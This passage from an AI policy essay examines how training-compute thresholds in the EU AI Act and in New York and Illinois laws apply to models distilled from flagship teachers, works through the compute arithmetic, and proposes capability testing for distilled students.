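The result for the student leaves out the computing that the teacher does. Running a model over a token without training it takes about $2N$ operations. If the flagship writes 500 billion tokens of the student's training text, it uses another $10^{24}$ operations. That brings the total to $4\times10^{24}$, still below the EU's threshold for the upper tier. But in logit distillation, the method Meta mostly used for Muse Glimmer, the teacher scores the possible next tokens throughout the student's training data. For all 20 trillion tokens, the total would be

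$$3\times10^{24}+2\times10^{12}\times(2\times10^{13})=4.3\times10^{25},$$

which is more than four times the EU's threshold.

Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training, so computation done only to train the student would be hard to exclude. If it counts, the same 25-billion-parameter student could be in either tier, depending on how much of its training involved the teacher. Under the American laws, it would be below the threshold in both cases.

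The original New York clause was written with distilled models in mind, but it would have had a similar problem. Whether it covered this model would have depended on how the developer counted costs. If the flagship's training cost $300 million and cost is proportional to the number of operations, the student's own training cost $3 million, too little for the clause to apply. If the cost of the teacher's scoring is included, the total is $43 million and the clause applies.

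### What compute leaves out

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the measure is practical. Developers plan their computing before training starts, so they can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree on which tests to run.

Training compute is an especially poor proxy for distilled models. Most of the compute went into training the teacher, and the student's total doesn't include it. A threshold based on the student's compute can't reflect the gains that Kaunismaa and colleagues found from using better teachers.

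Suppose distillation makes a student as capable as an ordinary model trained with $k$ times as much compute. The student in the example would match an ordinary model at the EU's upper threshold if $k$ were 3.3 and at the American threshold if $k$ were 33. The value of $k$ varies because the gap between siblings depends on the task. A developer can measure the gap by testing the student, but these laws don't require testing below the thresholds.

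Judging a model by its training compute can also overstate what it can do. In the Commission's example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't a general-purpose model, even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the lower-tier threshold. Most distilled models do similarly harmless work, and a rule that covered every model distilled from a flagship would cover them too.

Covering distilled siblings could create a large burden. Only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each of those 200 had five distilled siblings, covering them all would add 1,000 models. Regulators would have to read reports on models that pose almost no risk, and developers might stop offering cheap models that many people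 find useful.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have upper-tier models. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold or taking models' abilities into account. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update as of April 2026.

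Raising the compute threshold would free many harmless models from unnecessary duties, but it would also leave more of the capable students outside the upper tier. Taking abilities into account could help with both problems. A law could require the developer of a covered flagship to run short tests for dangerous abilities on each general-purpose model it distills from that flagship, and to do a full assessment only if the student came close to a level of concern. Most students would need only a few automated tests. The Code already uses such tests to determine when a developer may do less, and they could also be used to determine when it must do more. The $5 million minimum in New York's original clause was a cruder way to limit the burden, because it would have exempted a cheap student with dangerous abilities and covered an expensive one that only translated documents.
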